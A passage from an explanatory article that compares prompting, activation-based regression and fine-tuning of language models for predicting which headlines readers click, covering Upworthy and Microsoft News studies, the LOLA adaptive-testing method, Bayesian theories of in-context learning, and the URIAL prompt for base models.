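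These percentages apply to pairs with a clear winner, so they aren't comparable with those of Ye and colleagues. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got 86.5% of the pairs right, but on the harder task of picking the best of all the headlines in a test, it was right only 46.1% of the time, where chance was 25%. A model can therefore recognise large differences very well and still miss most of the recorded winners.

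The same effect appears with older models. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used 188 Upworthy tests in which one headline had clearly beaten every other. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 61.7% of them and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 54.8%. For both models, the prompt described a generic reader, and Maiorano averaged thirty scores per headline.

Maiorano mainly wanted to know whether a more realistic audience would help. He replaced the generic reader with ten personas based on the demographics of American social media users and averaged their scores. Accuracy fell to 42.0% for GPT-4.1 and 39.1% for Gemini. The demographic descriptions gave the models more to imitate but no evidence of what such people had clicked. The personas did better than the generic reader in a less carefully controlled comparison on Reddit posts, so this isn't a general result about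 personas.

The prompted models may have seen the winning headlines in training, because Upworthy published them and the archive is public. Jung and An also named the site and the years in their prompt for the Claude models. They found almost no verbatim recall in Qwen3-8B but didn't check the Claude models. Recall would have helped the prompted models pick winners, so it can't explain why they did worse than models trained on clicks.

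### Learning from clicks without changing the model

When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B in a prompt which headline it would click, its answers were barely better than chance. They then recorded the same model's internal activations for each headline, without changing its weights, and fitted a regression to predict the click results from these activations. The regression was right 81.3% of the time. The model's representation of a headline therefore already contained most of the information needed to predict the winner, but the prompt didn't get the model to use it.

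So outcome data can help a great deal even if nobody fine-tunes the language model. The embedding method of Ye and colleagues also left OpenAI's model unchanged and trained only a regression on clicks. Embedding all 77,245 headlines cost 29 cents, compared with $15.87 for putting the evaluation tests to GPT-4 with two demonstrations. Even Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, reached 41% when the researchers averaged the lists for each headline's words, about level with GPT-4's best prompt.

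Fine-tuning picked more winners than a regression on a model's embeddings or activations. For Llama-3-8B, a regression on embeddings from the unchanged model picked 42.8% of the winners, and fine-tuning the same model raised this to 46.9%. For Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning beat the regression on activations by about five points.

Jung and An tried several ways of fine-tuning. In one, the model reads a single headline $h$ and the question of whether a reader would click it, and its probabilities for the answers "click" and "skip" give a score:

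$$\ell(h) = \log\frac{P(\text{click} \mid h)}{P(\text{skip} \mid h)}$$

The predicted click rate for headline $j$ in test $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The term $\alpha_i$ represents the appeal of the article, which is the same for all its headlines. Without it, a dull headline could get a high score simply because it introduced a popular story. Training adjusts the model so that the predicted rates fit the recorded numbers of views and clicks.

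This version got 87.4% of the pairs right. The version in the table, which learned to predict each headline's share of the clicks among a list of rivals, got 86.5%, and the difference may be due to chance. The exact training objective seems to have mattered much less than having click data. Training on only a quarter of the data lowered accuracy to 77.8%, which is still better than Opus 5.5.

Fine-tuning doesn't always give the best results. In *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to choose the best headline, and it was right in 35.70% of tests. A small neural network that predicted click-through rates from embeddings was right in 42.79%. Sirsat and colleagues call the dataset proprietary, but it is probably the same Upworthy data that Ye and colleagues used, because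 it has "lola" in its name and exactly as many tests (3,263) as their evaluation set. If so, the fine-tuned model was only a few percentage points better than guessing.

Jung and An got the opposite result with a model of the same size, so the training method is probably the reason. Sirsat and colleagues trained their model to write out the winning option, and about 2% of its answers named an option that wasn't on the list. Jung and An's model scored each headline and learned from click counts as well as from which headline won. Sirsat and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against their training method than against fine-tuning small models in general.

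### Information about the reader

Upworthy's records contain only totals, so every method above has to predict how an average reader will respond. A company with user accounts also has data about individual readers, and it can put some of that data in a prompt.

Jung and An tested this on click records from Microsoft News. They gave models up to five headlines from a list shown to one user, and the task was to pick the one the user had clicked. Without information about the user, Sonnet 5.5 was right 28.7% of the time, against a chance level of about 22%. When the prompt also listed up to ten headlines the user had clicked before, its accuracy rose to 38.1%. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the same history did no better, scoring 38.1% on 3,000 further cases where Sonnet scored 38.6%.

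Here prompting closed the gap. The ten earlier clicks are themselves outcome data, and a person who has clicked on football stories is likely to click on another one, which a language model can work out without training. Learning what makes one headline better than another for the same story seems to take many more examples. (For predicting how long people would watch a video, the viewing history also helped Sonnet, while the fine-tuned model failed to make use of it. Fine-tuning was far ahead on likes for short videos, by 78% to 58% on 200 new videos when both models had a description of the images.)

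Examples of a user's past behaviour can also make predictions worse. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (Qiu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions on X to popular posts about COVID-19 vaccines. A model had to predict whether a user would repost a post, quote it with a comment or write a new post on the same subject. The three reactions were equally common in the data, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

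DeepSeek-R1 was right 53.2% of the time when given a description of the user. Adding examples of the user's earlier reactions reduced its accuracy to 33.7%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 28.8%, and o1-mini's from 52.8% to 44.2%. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a much smaller and older language model, was right 57.1% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini did worst with one example and improved steadily with more. But the number of examples depended on how many past reactions the dataset had for each user, so the results for one example and for five come from different people. The improvement may have come from active users being easier to predict.

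The same examples that hurt the models' predictions of what a user would do helped them imitate how the user writes. DeepSeek-R1's generated posts matched the sentiment of the user's real post 68.9% of the time with the examples and 62.6% without them. The other two models also improved.

### Simulated A/B tests

Companies also want to use such predictions in place of experiments. In a simulated A/B test, a language model stands in for the users and responds to both versions, and the company compares the responses. The test needs to predict the size of the difference as well as the winner, because the company needs both to decide whether a change is worth making.

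Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined this at Spotify with the Upworthy data. In 417 of the tests, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, a question lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate each headline's click-through rate ten times and averaged the answers. In these estimates, a question also lowered the rate, but by only 0.045 points, 39% of the actual drop.

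Jung and An found a similar weakness in other models. Readers tended to avoid questions: in the actual results, the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17. The correlation was −0.07 for Opus 5.5's choices and +0.08 for those of the prompted Qwen3-8B, which tended to choose questions more often. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on clicks, its correlation was about −0.17.

Persson and colleagues didn't fine-tune their model. They corrected its answers afterwards by estimating a calibration function from tests with known results:

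$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x,\; Y^* = y^*\,\big]$$

Here $Y^*$ is the model's estimate for a headline, $X$ is other facts about the test, such as headline length and the week, and $Y$ is the click-through rate among real readers. If headlines that the model estimates at 2% usually get 1.2%, the function replaces 2% with 1.2%. The company then compares the corrected estimates for the two versions.

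A linear calibration recovered 48% of the effect. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible, recovered 68% and 62%. The paper says these two methods close the gap, but this only means that the remaining difference was within the margin of error. Their estimates still missed about a third of the effect, and 417 tests are too few to tell whether that was chance.

Calibration assumes that the corrected estimate captures everything about the change that affects users, and that the model's answers relate to real behaviour in the same way in the new test as in the old ones. Past data can show that the first assumption fails, but can't show that it will hold for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to defend for ideas a company has never tried on people, which is where simulation would be most useful.

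### Combining predictions with live tests

Ye and colleagues also chose to keep experiments. Their method, the LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm (LOLA), starts with a model's predictions and corrects them using readers' clicks.

In an ordinary A/B test, each headline gets the same number of views until the test ends, so many readers see the weak ones. An adaptive test shifts readers towards the better headlines while it is running. One common method, upper confidence bound (UCB), calculates an optimistic estimate for each headline by adding a margin for uncertainty to its click-through rate so far. The margin shrinks as the headline gets more views. UCB shows the next reader the headline with the highest estimate. Its weakness is that it starts with no information, so it has to show every headline to readers first.

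LOLA fills this gap by treating the model's prediction as if it were click data from earlier readers. Ye and colleagues gave it the weight of $m = 1{,}000$ imaginary views per headline, a number they chose by testing several values on a separate part of the data. If the model predicts a click-through rate of 2%, the headline starts with 20 imaginary clicks. If it then gets 10 clicks from 1,000 real views, the combined estimate is 30 clicks from 2,000 views, or 1.5%.

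At step $t$, let $c$ and $n$ be a headline's real clicks and views so far, and let $\hat{p}$ be the predicted rate. LOLA calculates one bound from the real data alone and another that includes the prediction:

$$U_1 = \frac{c}{n} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{c + m\hat{p}}{n + m} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n + m}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. LOLA takes the smaller of $U_1$ and $U_2$ for each headline, then shows the headline with the highest value. Taking the smaller bound protects against predictions that are much too high. With $U_2$ alone, a bad headline with a high prediction would keep getting views until the real clicks outweighed the imaginary ones.

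Ye and colleagues compared the methods in simulations based on the Upworthy tests, using predictions from the fine-tuned Llama. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative.

| Views available per headline | Compared with an A/B test | Compared with UCB | Compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8.7% | +7.0% | +0.1% |
| 400 | +5.8% | +4.0% | +3.0% |
| 1,000 | +5.1% | +2.2% | +5.0% |

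Fifty views per headline are too few to learn anything from, so a company might as well use the predicted winner. With 1,000 views, the prediction alone did no better than an A/B test that compared headlines on a fifth of the traffic and then showed everyone else the winner, and LOLA did better than both.

The simulations treat each headline's recorded click-through rate as its true rate. Part of the recorded difference between headlines is noise, so this probably exaggerates how much they differ, and the gains in a live test could be smaller. The method doesn't require fine-tuning and could also use predictions from a prompted model. Less accurate predictions should get a smaller $m$, and with $m = 0$ the method is ordinary UCB.

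## Why can examples in a prompt fail to convey an objective?

Two or five past results in the prompt barely helped GPT-4 on the Upworthy headlines, while models trained on thousands of results did much better. A Bayesian theory of in-context learning suggests two possible reasons. It treats a pretrained model as a large collection of tasks the model has already learned, and a prompt as evidence for selecting the one the user wants. On this view, prompting can fail because the model hasn't learned a suitable task, or because the prompt provides too little evidence to select the right one.

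### Prompts as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that most documents stick to one subject and format. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences what kind of document it is continuing. The paper calls this hidden property the document's concept.

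A few-shot prompt relies on the same inference. One of the paper's examples contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Few real documents look like this, but the lines fit a biography better than most other kinds of document, and a biography would continue with a nationality. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

In the theory, the model's prediction is an average over all concepts $c$, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

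$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid c)\,p(c)$. The first factor measures how well the concept explains the prompt, and the second measures how common the concept was in pretraining.

Each new example shifts the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples and $\theta$ a rival. After $n$ examples, the evidence multiplies the rival's weight relative to that of $\theta^*$ by $e^{n r_n}$, where $r_n$ is the average of

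$$\log \frac{p(\text{example} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{example} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer.

The complication is that prompts don't look like pretraining text. In a biography, "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples add misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still wins in the long run if

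$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every rival $\theta$. The left side adds up, over the $k$ tokens of an example, how strongly each token distinguishes $\theta^*$ from the rival. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural starts and separators. Longer examples meet the condition more easily because they contain more tokens that carry information.

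The team tested the theory on artificial data generated from five concepts. Small models were more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples. For one model, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. In some settings, a few examples gave worse results than none, perhaps because the prompt's unusual format lowered accuracy before the examples provided enough evidence. In-context learning failed completely when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining.

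### When the best possible prompt is good enough

That last failure suggests a limit on prompting, which Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) made more precise in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They define a task $\tau$ as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In their version of pretraining, a program repeatedly picks a task at random, draws a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to lower its log-loss. Real web text isn't labeled by task, but it comes from many kinds of writers and documents, so they argue that large language models implicitly learn in a similar way.

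A network that minimised this loss perfectly would predict the next token $x_n$ from the earlier tokens $x_{<n}$ as follows:

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\; P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

This is a mixture of one predictor per task. Before the network receives any tokens, each task's weight is its prior, or how often it came up in pretraining. A prompt changes only the weights $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$, while fine-tuning can also change the predictors.

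The paper calls a prompt optimal if the prompted model then predicts the target as well as a model built for that target from the start. A prompt can come as close to this as desired when

$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^{\text{Target}}) \quad\text{and}\quad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^{\text{Target}}) > 0$$

The symbol $\delta$ means that all the probability is on one task. The target is a single task, and pretraining gave it a probability above zero, so a long enough prompt can move nearly all the probability to that task.

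The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Genewein and colleagues describe two situations where prompting may fail without it. In one, the target mixes several tasks. Evidence usually concentrates the weight on one task, so a prompt may be unable to keep it divided between two. In the other, the target includes a substantially new task, one that needs behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the mixture. The new task's prior weight is zero, so no amount of evidence can raise it.

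### The coin experiment

The paper tests the theory on coin flips, for which the ideal predictions are known exactly. The researchers pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older type. Each training sequence had 100 flips from one coin, whose bias (its probability of heads) was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails from such a coin, the ideal forecast of another head is given by Laplace's rule:

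$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

The first target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, which meets the condition. A prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails brings the ideal forecast to $21/102$, or about 0.206. Six flips are too few to get that close. One head and five tails, for example, give 0.25. The researchers tried every possible six-flip prompt, and none reached the optimum.

A soft prompt of the same length did. Soft prompting replaces the prompt's tokens with vectors and trains those vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. A user can't type such a prompt, because the vectors don't correspond to any tokens.

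The second target was a mixture. Each sequence came from a coin with a bias of 0.2 or one with a bias of 0.8, with equal probability, and the network had to work out which from the flips. After one head, the 0.8 coin has a probability of 0.8, so the ideal forecast is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

After ten heads, the sequence almost certainly comes from the 0.8 coin, so the forecast is about 0.80. It can't go higher, because no coin in this target lands on heads more often.

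The table compares these forecasts with those of an ideal predictor pretrained on coins of every bias. They follow from Bayes' rule and Laplace's rule.

| Predictor | Forecast after one head | Forecast after ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two coins | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained, no prompt | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Pretrained, prompt of two heads and two tails | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Pretrained, prompt of three heads and three tails | 0.56 | 0.78 |

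Without a prompt, the pretrained predictor's forecast is nearly right after one head but far too confident after ten, because its predictions include the possibility of coins that almost always land on heads. A balanced prompt corrects the forecast after ten heads by making such extreme coins less plausible. But it also makes the forecast after one head worse, because the first flip now changes the prediction less.

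An unbalanced prompt doesn't solve the problem either. A prompt of one head raises the predicted probability of heads after another head to 0.75, but after a tail the prediction is 0.50, and the ideal is 0.32. To match the target, the predictor must assign probability to two separate biases and none to those in between. If it starts with coins of every bias, any sequence of flips produces a distribution with a single peak, which can move and get narrower but can't split in two.

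The experimental results were consistent with this. Genewein and colleagues tested ordinary token prompts and three kinds of trained vectors as prefixes, and none reached the optimum for the two coins. Soft prompts came closest, but extending them from 6 to 25 vectors didn't close the gap. Training all the weights reached the optimum in both networks. LoRA also reached it on the Transformer, the only network they tried it on.

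The limit depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both coins possible. The paper also constructs predictors that a prompt can steer to any target in a very broad class, though the prompt may need to be extremely long. Nobody knows the mixture a commercial language model learned in pretraining well enough to say which case applies.

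### Typical examples can be poor prompts

Even when a good prompt exists, demonstrations of the target may not be the best choice. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a predictor pretrained on two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7. The best prompt for making it behave like the 0.7 coin is all heads, rather than the more obvious mix of about 70% heads.

In three flips, two heads and a tail are typical of the 0.7 coin, but they leave an 18% probability that the sequence came from the other coin. Three heads reduce this to about 2%. A tail is realistic, but it is also evidence for the wrong coin. The best prompt is the one that best rules out the alternatives, which depend on pretraining data that users usually can't inspect.

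If the target is a coin with a bias of 0.6, which pretraining didn't include, the proportion of heads in the best prompt has no obvious relation to 0.6. Wenliang and colleagues also report that expert demonstrations were less effective than the best prompt on two-armed bandits, where a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs.

If language models behave the same way, a list of typical winning subject lines may be a weak prompt even for a model that has learned what the audience likes. Most winning lines look like ordinary ones, so they give the model little evidence that the task is to write winning lines rather than ordinary ones.

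### What a prefix can change inside a transformer

The Bayesian theory describes an ideal predictor. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a related conclusion from the workings of the network itself. A transformer contains attention layers, in which each position in the text takes in information from other positions, in proportions that the weights determine. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. If someone adds one vector in front of the text, at position 0, the new attention is

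$$A^{\text{prefix}}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\big(1 - A^{\text{prefix}}_{i0}\big)$$

The prefix receives some of the attention, which reduces the attention to every other word by the same factor. If a position attended twice as much to one word as to another before the prefix was added, it still does. Fine-tuning can change these proportions because it changes the weights that determine them.

The paper illustrates this with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. To start its answer, the network attends mostly to the smallest numbers. Full fine-tuning shifted its attention to the largest numbers, which taught it to sort in descending order. Prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer, failed to teach it this. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills from pretraining and combine them to solve some similar new tasks, but can't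 teach completely new behaviour.

The formula is exact only where the prefix has not changed the text's own inputs to a layer, as in the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has already influenced these inputs, so the proportions can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, although the results were still poor. The 2023 preprint of the attention paper states that prompting methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but Genewein and colleagues quote a version with "may not be able to" in place of "cannot".

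A simple count also shows a limit on prompts made of ordinary tokens. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most $V$ different rules for turning a one-token question into a one-token answer, but $V^V$ such rules exist. With a three-token vocabulary, that is 3 rules out of 27. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights has a prompt of practical length for each possible set of answers. They also prove that prompts much shorter than the task usually add little, while very long ones can lead to the same answer whatever the question.

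This means that some conceivable tasks can't be achieved with any prompt, but many conceivable tasks consist of arbitrary answers that nobody would want. Writing for a particular audience may or may not be among the tasks that prompting can't achieve.

### Learning beyond the training tasks

Experiments on new tasks give more mixed results. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden vector $\mathbf{w}$ of eight numbers. Given pairs of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and outputs $y = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, the model had to predict the output for the next input.

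The pretraining data contained a fixed number of different vectors. An ideal Bayesian predictor for this data would consider only those vectors, so for a new one it would produce a blend of the old vectors that best fit the examples. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, instead estimates the vector directly from the examples and also works for new vectors.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor and did badly on new vectors. With many more tasks, its predictions approached those of ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. More training data for the same tasks made the model more specialised below this threshold and better at new tasks above it.

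The transformer learned new tasks from examples because it did not fully minimise its pretraining loss. A perfect predictor for the pretraining data would have done worse on those tasks, so the theoretical limit on new tasks doesn't necessarily apply to real networks.

These new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested a larger change. Their tasks were vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained a transformer on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction and tested it on the rest of the sphere. Once that angle reached about 120°, or about 135° with noisy outputs, the transformer did well everywhere, even on vectors pointing almost opposite to the fixed direction. On those distant tasks, it beat the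 best Bayesian predictor for its training region, which can't produce a vector outside that region.

The training region has to be large, though. In ten dimensions, vectors within 120° of a given direction cover about 94% of the sphere, so training left out only a small part. Models trained on a 45° region, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, showed some ability outside it but did not generalize as well. Every task, including the new ones, was also a linear function. An audience's taste may differ in less regular ways from what a language model has learned.

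Later theory supports a gradual limit more than a sharp one. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, derive an upper bound on few-shot error with an extra term that depends on the distance between the pretraining tasks and the target tasks. The guarantee weakens as that distance grows, but this doesn't prove that the error itself must grow. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, separate errors in selecting a task from errors in generalising to unseen tasks and sequences. Pretraining data in which unusual tasks are more common helps a model select the right task after a shift, but generalisation suffers when training data is limited. Azizian and Hasan interpret the work of Goddard and colleagues and two other studies as evidence that extrapolation is limited.

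### Building a new task from known ones

A task can also be new as a whole but consist of familiar steps. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider a target with a prior weight of zero that someone has broken down into $K$ known subtasks. The model never has to select the whole task. It selects and carries out one subtask at a time, and each of them has a prior weight above zero. With $N$ demonstrations of every step, the total error is at most

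$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\right]$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the rate at which demonstrations distinguish subtask $k$ from competing subtasks, $\beta_k$ is the difficulty of that step regardless of the number of demonstrations, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the difference between the real model and the ideal one. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. The errors from all the steps add up, so a large error in one step can make the whole result wrong.

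The team tested this with a small Llama model on seven-digit addition. One plan used operations the model had been trained on, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by ten. Another required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably. The first plan gave steadier probabilities for the correct output from step to step. The second gave worse results than asking for the answer directly.

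So a prompt may be able to produce a new behaviour. Nextdoor's best email prompt arguably did this by combining two familiar tasks, finding the interesting part of a post and copying it. But Tong and colleagues assume the plan is already available, and a company that wants more clicks usually doesn't know which steps lead to them.

### Three explanations for weak results on engagement

How much of this applies to engagement is a matter of interpretation. The theorems concern idealised predictors, most of the experiments use coins, vectors or arithmetic, and none of these papers measures clicks. Large language models also may not follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that found their in-context predictions violate a property that Bayesian learning requires.

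Still, the theory helps to separate three explanations that could all be meant by "the model wasn't trained for engagement." They make different predictions about the effects of adding demonstrations to the prompt and of training the model's weights on the same kind of data.

| Explanation | Adding demonstrations | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is missing from what the model learned | Little gain however many there are, unless known skills can be combined | Large gain, given enough data to learn something new |
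| The model learned it, but the prompt doesn't pick it out | Quick gain from a few examples that rule out other tasks, little from ambiguous ones | Gain from fairly little data, up to about the level of the best prompt |
| The signal is too weak for a few examples | Slow gain over many examples, faster when each result is more reliable | Also slow, so training on a few examples fails too |

Examples in a prompt can fail to convey an objective that the model never learned in training. The model may have learned what people on the internet generally click on, but no task that matches the habits of a particular audience. It would then produce text for the closest task it did learn, such as writing advertising copy.

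The second explanation is that the examples may fit more than one task. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, which fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". A model that can do both tasks may still apply the wrong one to the United States. Adding Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would show that the task is to name the largest city. In their experiment on naming the sport associated with a country, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was 20.2% accurate with eight ambiguous examples and 60.2% accurate with eight distinctive ones.

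Winning subject lines are usually ambiguous in this sense. Five of them may fit the instructions "write what these readers click", "write a short subject line" and "write like a neighbour" about equally well. Adding the losing lines would help rule out some of these instructions, but only if the winners and losers differ consistently.

The third explanation concerns how much each result reveals. Suppose a prompt has to establish whether an audience prefers headlines that are questions or avoids them. Each demonstration contains a question, a statement and the winner. If the type that readers prefer wins a share $p$ of these tests, one demonstration increases the log-odds of the right conclusion by an average of

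$$(2p - 1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 means raising the log odds by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. On average, this takes one or two demonstrations if $p$ is 0.95, about 37 if $p$ is 0.6, and about 150 if $p$ is 0.55. These counts cover only one feature of a headline, and an audience's taste involves many. Demonstrations of translation or arithmetic are much closer to the 0.95 case, because a correct answer fits the right task and almost no other.

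The Upworthy results from the previous section conflict with the claim that the model lacks the objective entirely. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than chance with no click data in its prompt, so it had clearly learned something relevant to engagement.

The regression on Qwen3-8B's activations and Claude Haiku 5.5's sensitivity to the wording of the question both suggest that the prompt selects poorly. But the regression needed thousands of results to find the relevant pattern, and fine-tuning was less accurate with less data, as we would expect if each result contributes only a little.

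Poor selection and weak signal together are therefore the most likely explanation for Upworthy. The test with wrong winners used too few examples to settle the matter. A better test would put a few hundred results in a model's prompt and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same results. If the prompted model matched the fine-tuned copy, the objective was probably not missing.

A missing objective is a more plausible explanation when the audience is smaller or more unusual. Upworthy's style was famous and widely imitated, so a language model has probably seen a lot of text about it. It probably hasn't seen much about the users of a typical company's app.

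The limit on mixtures may matter more for chatbots than for emails. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones. The ideal chatbot would adapt sharply after a user's first reaction and then stop adapting, like the ideal predictor for the two coins. But demonstrations from both groups might lead it to write medium-length answers for everyone. An email's subject line must be finished before the reader reacts, so the problem doesn't arise there in the same form.

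### Imitating winners

A further problem arises when the model has to write text, not just predict which text will win. The theory explains how a model can infer from demonstrations of good output what kind of text comes next, but text that resembles past winners is not necessarily the text most likely to win.

Suppose a company always tests two subject lines against each other, so half of all lines win. A rare style makes up 10% of the lines and wins 80% of its tests. Its share of the winners is then

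$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.50} = 0.16$$

A model that learned the distribution of winners perfectly would use this style only 16% of the time. Choosing the most probable style every time wouldn't help, since most winners are in more common styles. Seeing that the rare style is better requires comparing how often it wins with how often it loses, and a list of winners doesn't include the losses.

Supervised fine-tuning on winning texts, which Nextdoor tried, has the same weakness even though it changes the weights.

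## How close do examples in a prompt come to a fine-tuned assistant?

Prompting should work best when the base model can already produce the desired behaviour and a few examples can show clearly what it is. The best-studied case is the chat assistant, where several groups have tested how much of the fine-tuning a few examples can replace.

### A style the model already has

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning it into an assistant mostly teaches it which style and format to use. "Alignment" here means training a model to respond as users want. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023, after getting good results from a 65-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, assistant-like text already has a prior weight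 above zero, so a prompt can select it.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat respond to 1,000 requests and checked how the base model would have ranked each chosen token in the same place. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly words that set tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with refusals and safety warnings, while the words that carried facts rarely changed.

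These percentages overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model always received the text the chat model had written so far. Once an answer begins with "Thank you for asking! The", much of what follows is easy to predict. A 300-token answer would still have about 23 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a different choice at any of them could change the rest of the answer.

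The two models disagreed most near the start of an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this in *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, where their method keeps the examples in the prompt while a base model writes its first ten tokens, then removes the examples but carries over some of the internal activations they produced. This gave better answers than leaving the examples in place throughout. A subject line may be only about ten tokens long, so almost all of its tokens could be among the early ones that tuning and examples affect most.

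### Three examples instead of training

If fine-tuning mostly selects a style, a prompt that shows the style should do nearly as well. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, for base models. It has a general instruction and three fixed questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The questions cover types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The third answer is a polite refusal. The answers open with a greeting, use numbered lists where they fit, and end on a friendly note.

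GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of their answers to a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model | Engagement | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no examples | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b, plainly written examples | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (fine-tuned) | 4.70 | 4.47 |
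| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (fine-tuned) | 4.47 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.85 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (fine-tuned) | 4.75 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 4.61 | 4.80 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their fine-tuned versions. Most of the gain came from the style of the examples, since plainly written ones hardly helped. Human annotators also compared answers to 100 of the requests and called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70b pairs a tie. In the remaining pairs, they chose URIAL about twice as often as the fine-tuned model.

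The engagement column contains GPT-4's ratings of how engaging and natural an answer sounded in conversation, from 1 for a robotic or boring tone to 5 for a human-like one. A prompt seems to beat GPT-4 in this column, but the ratings don't measure whether users would reply or come back. URIAL's instruction also tells the model to use "an engaging tone", so the model was told to aim for the quality that GPT-4 was scoring.

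### A second benchmark

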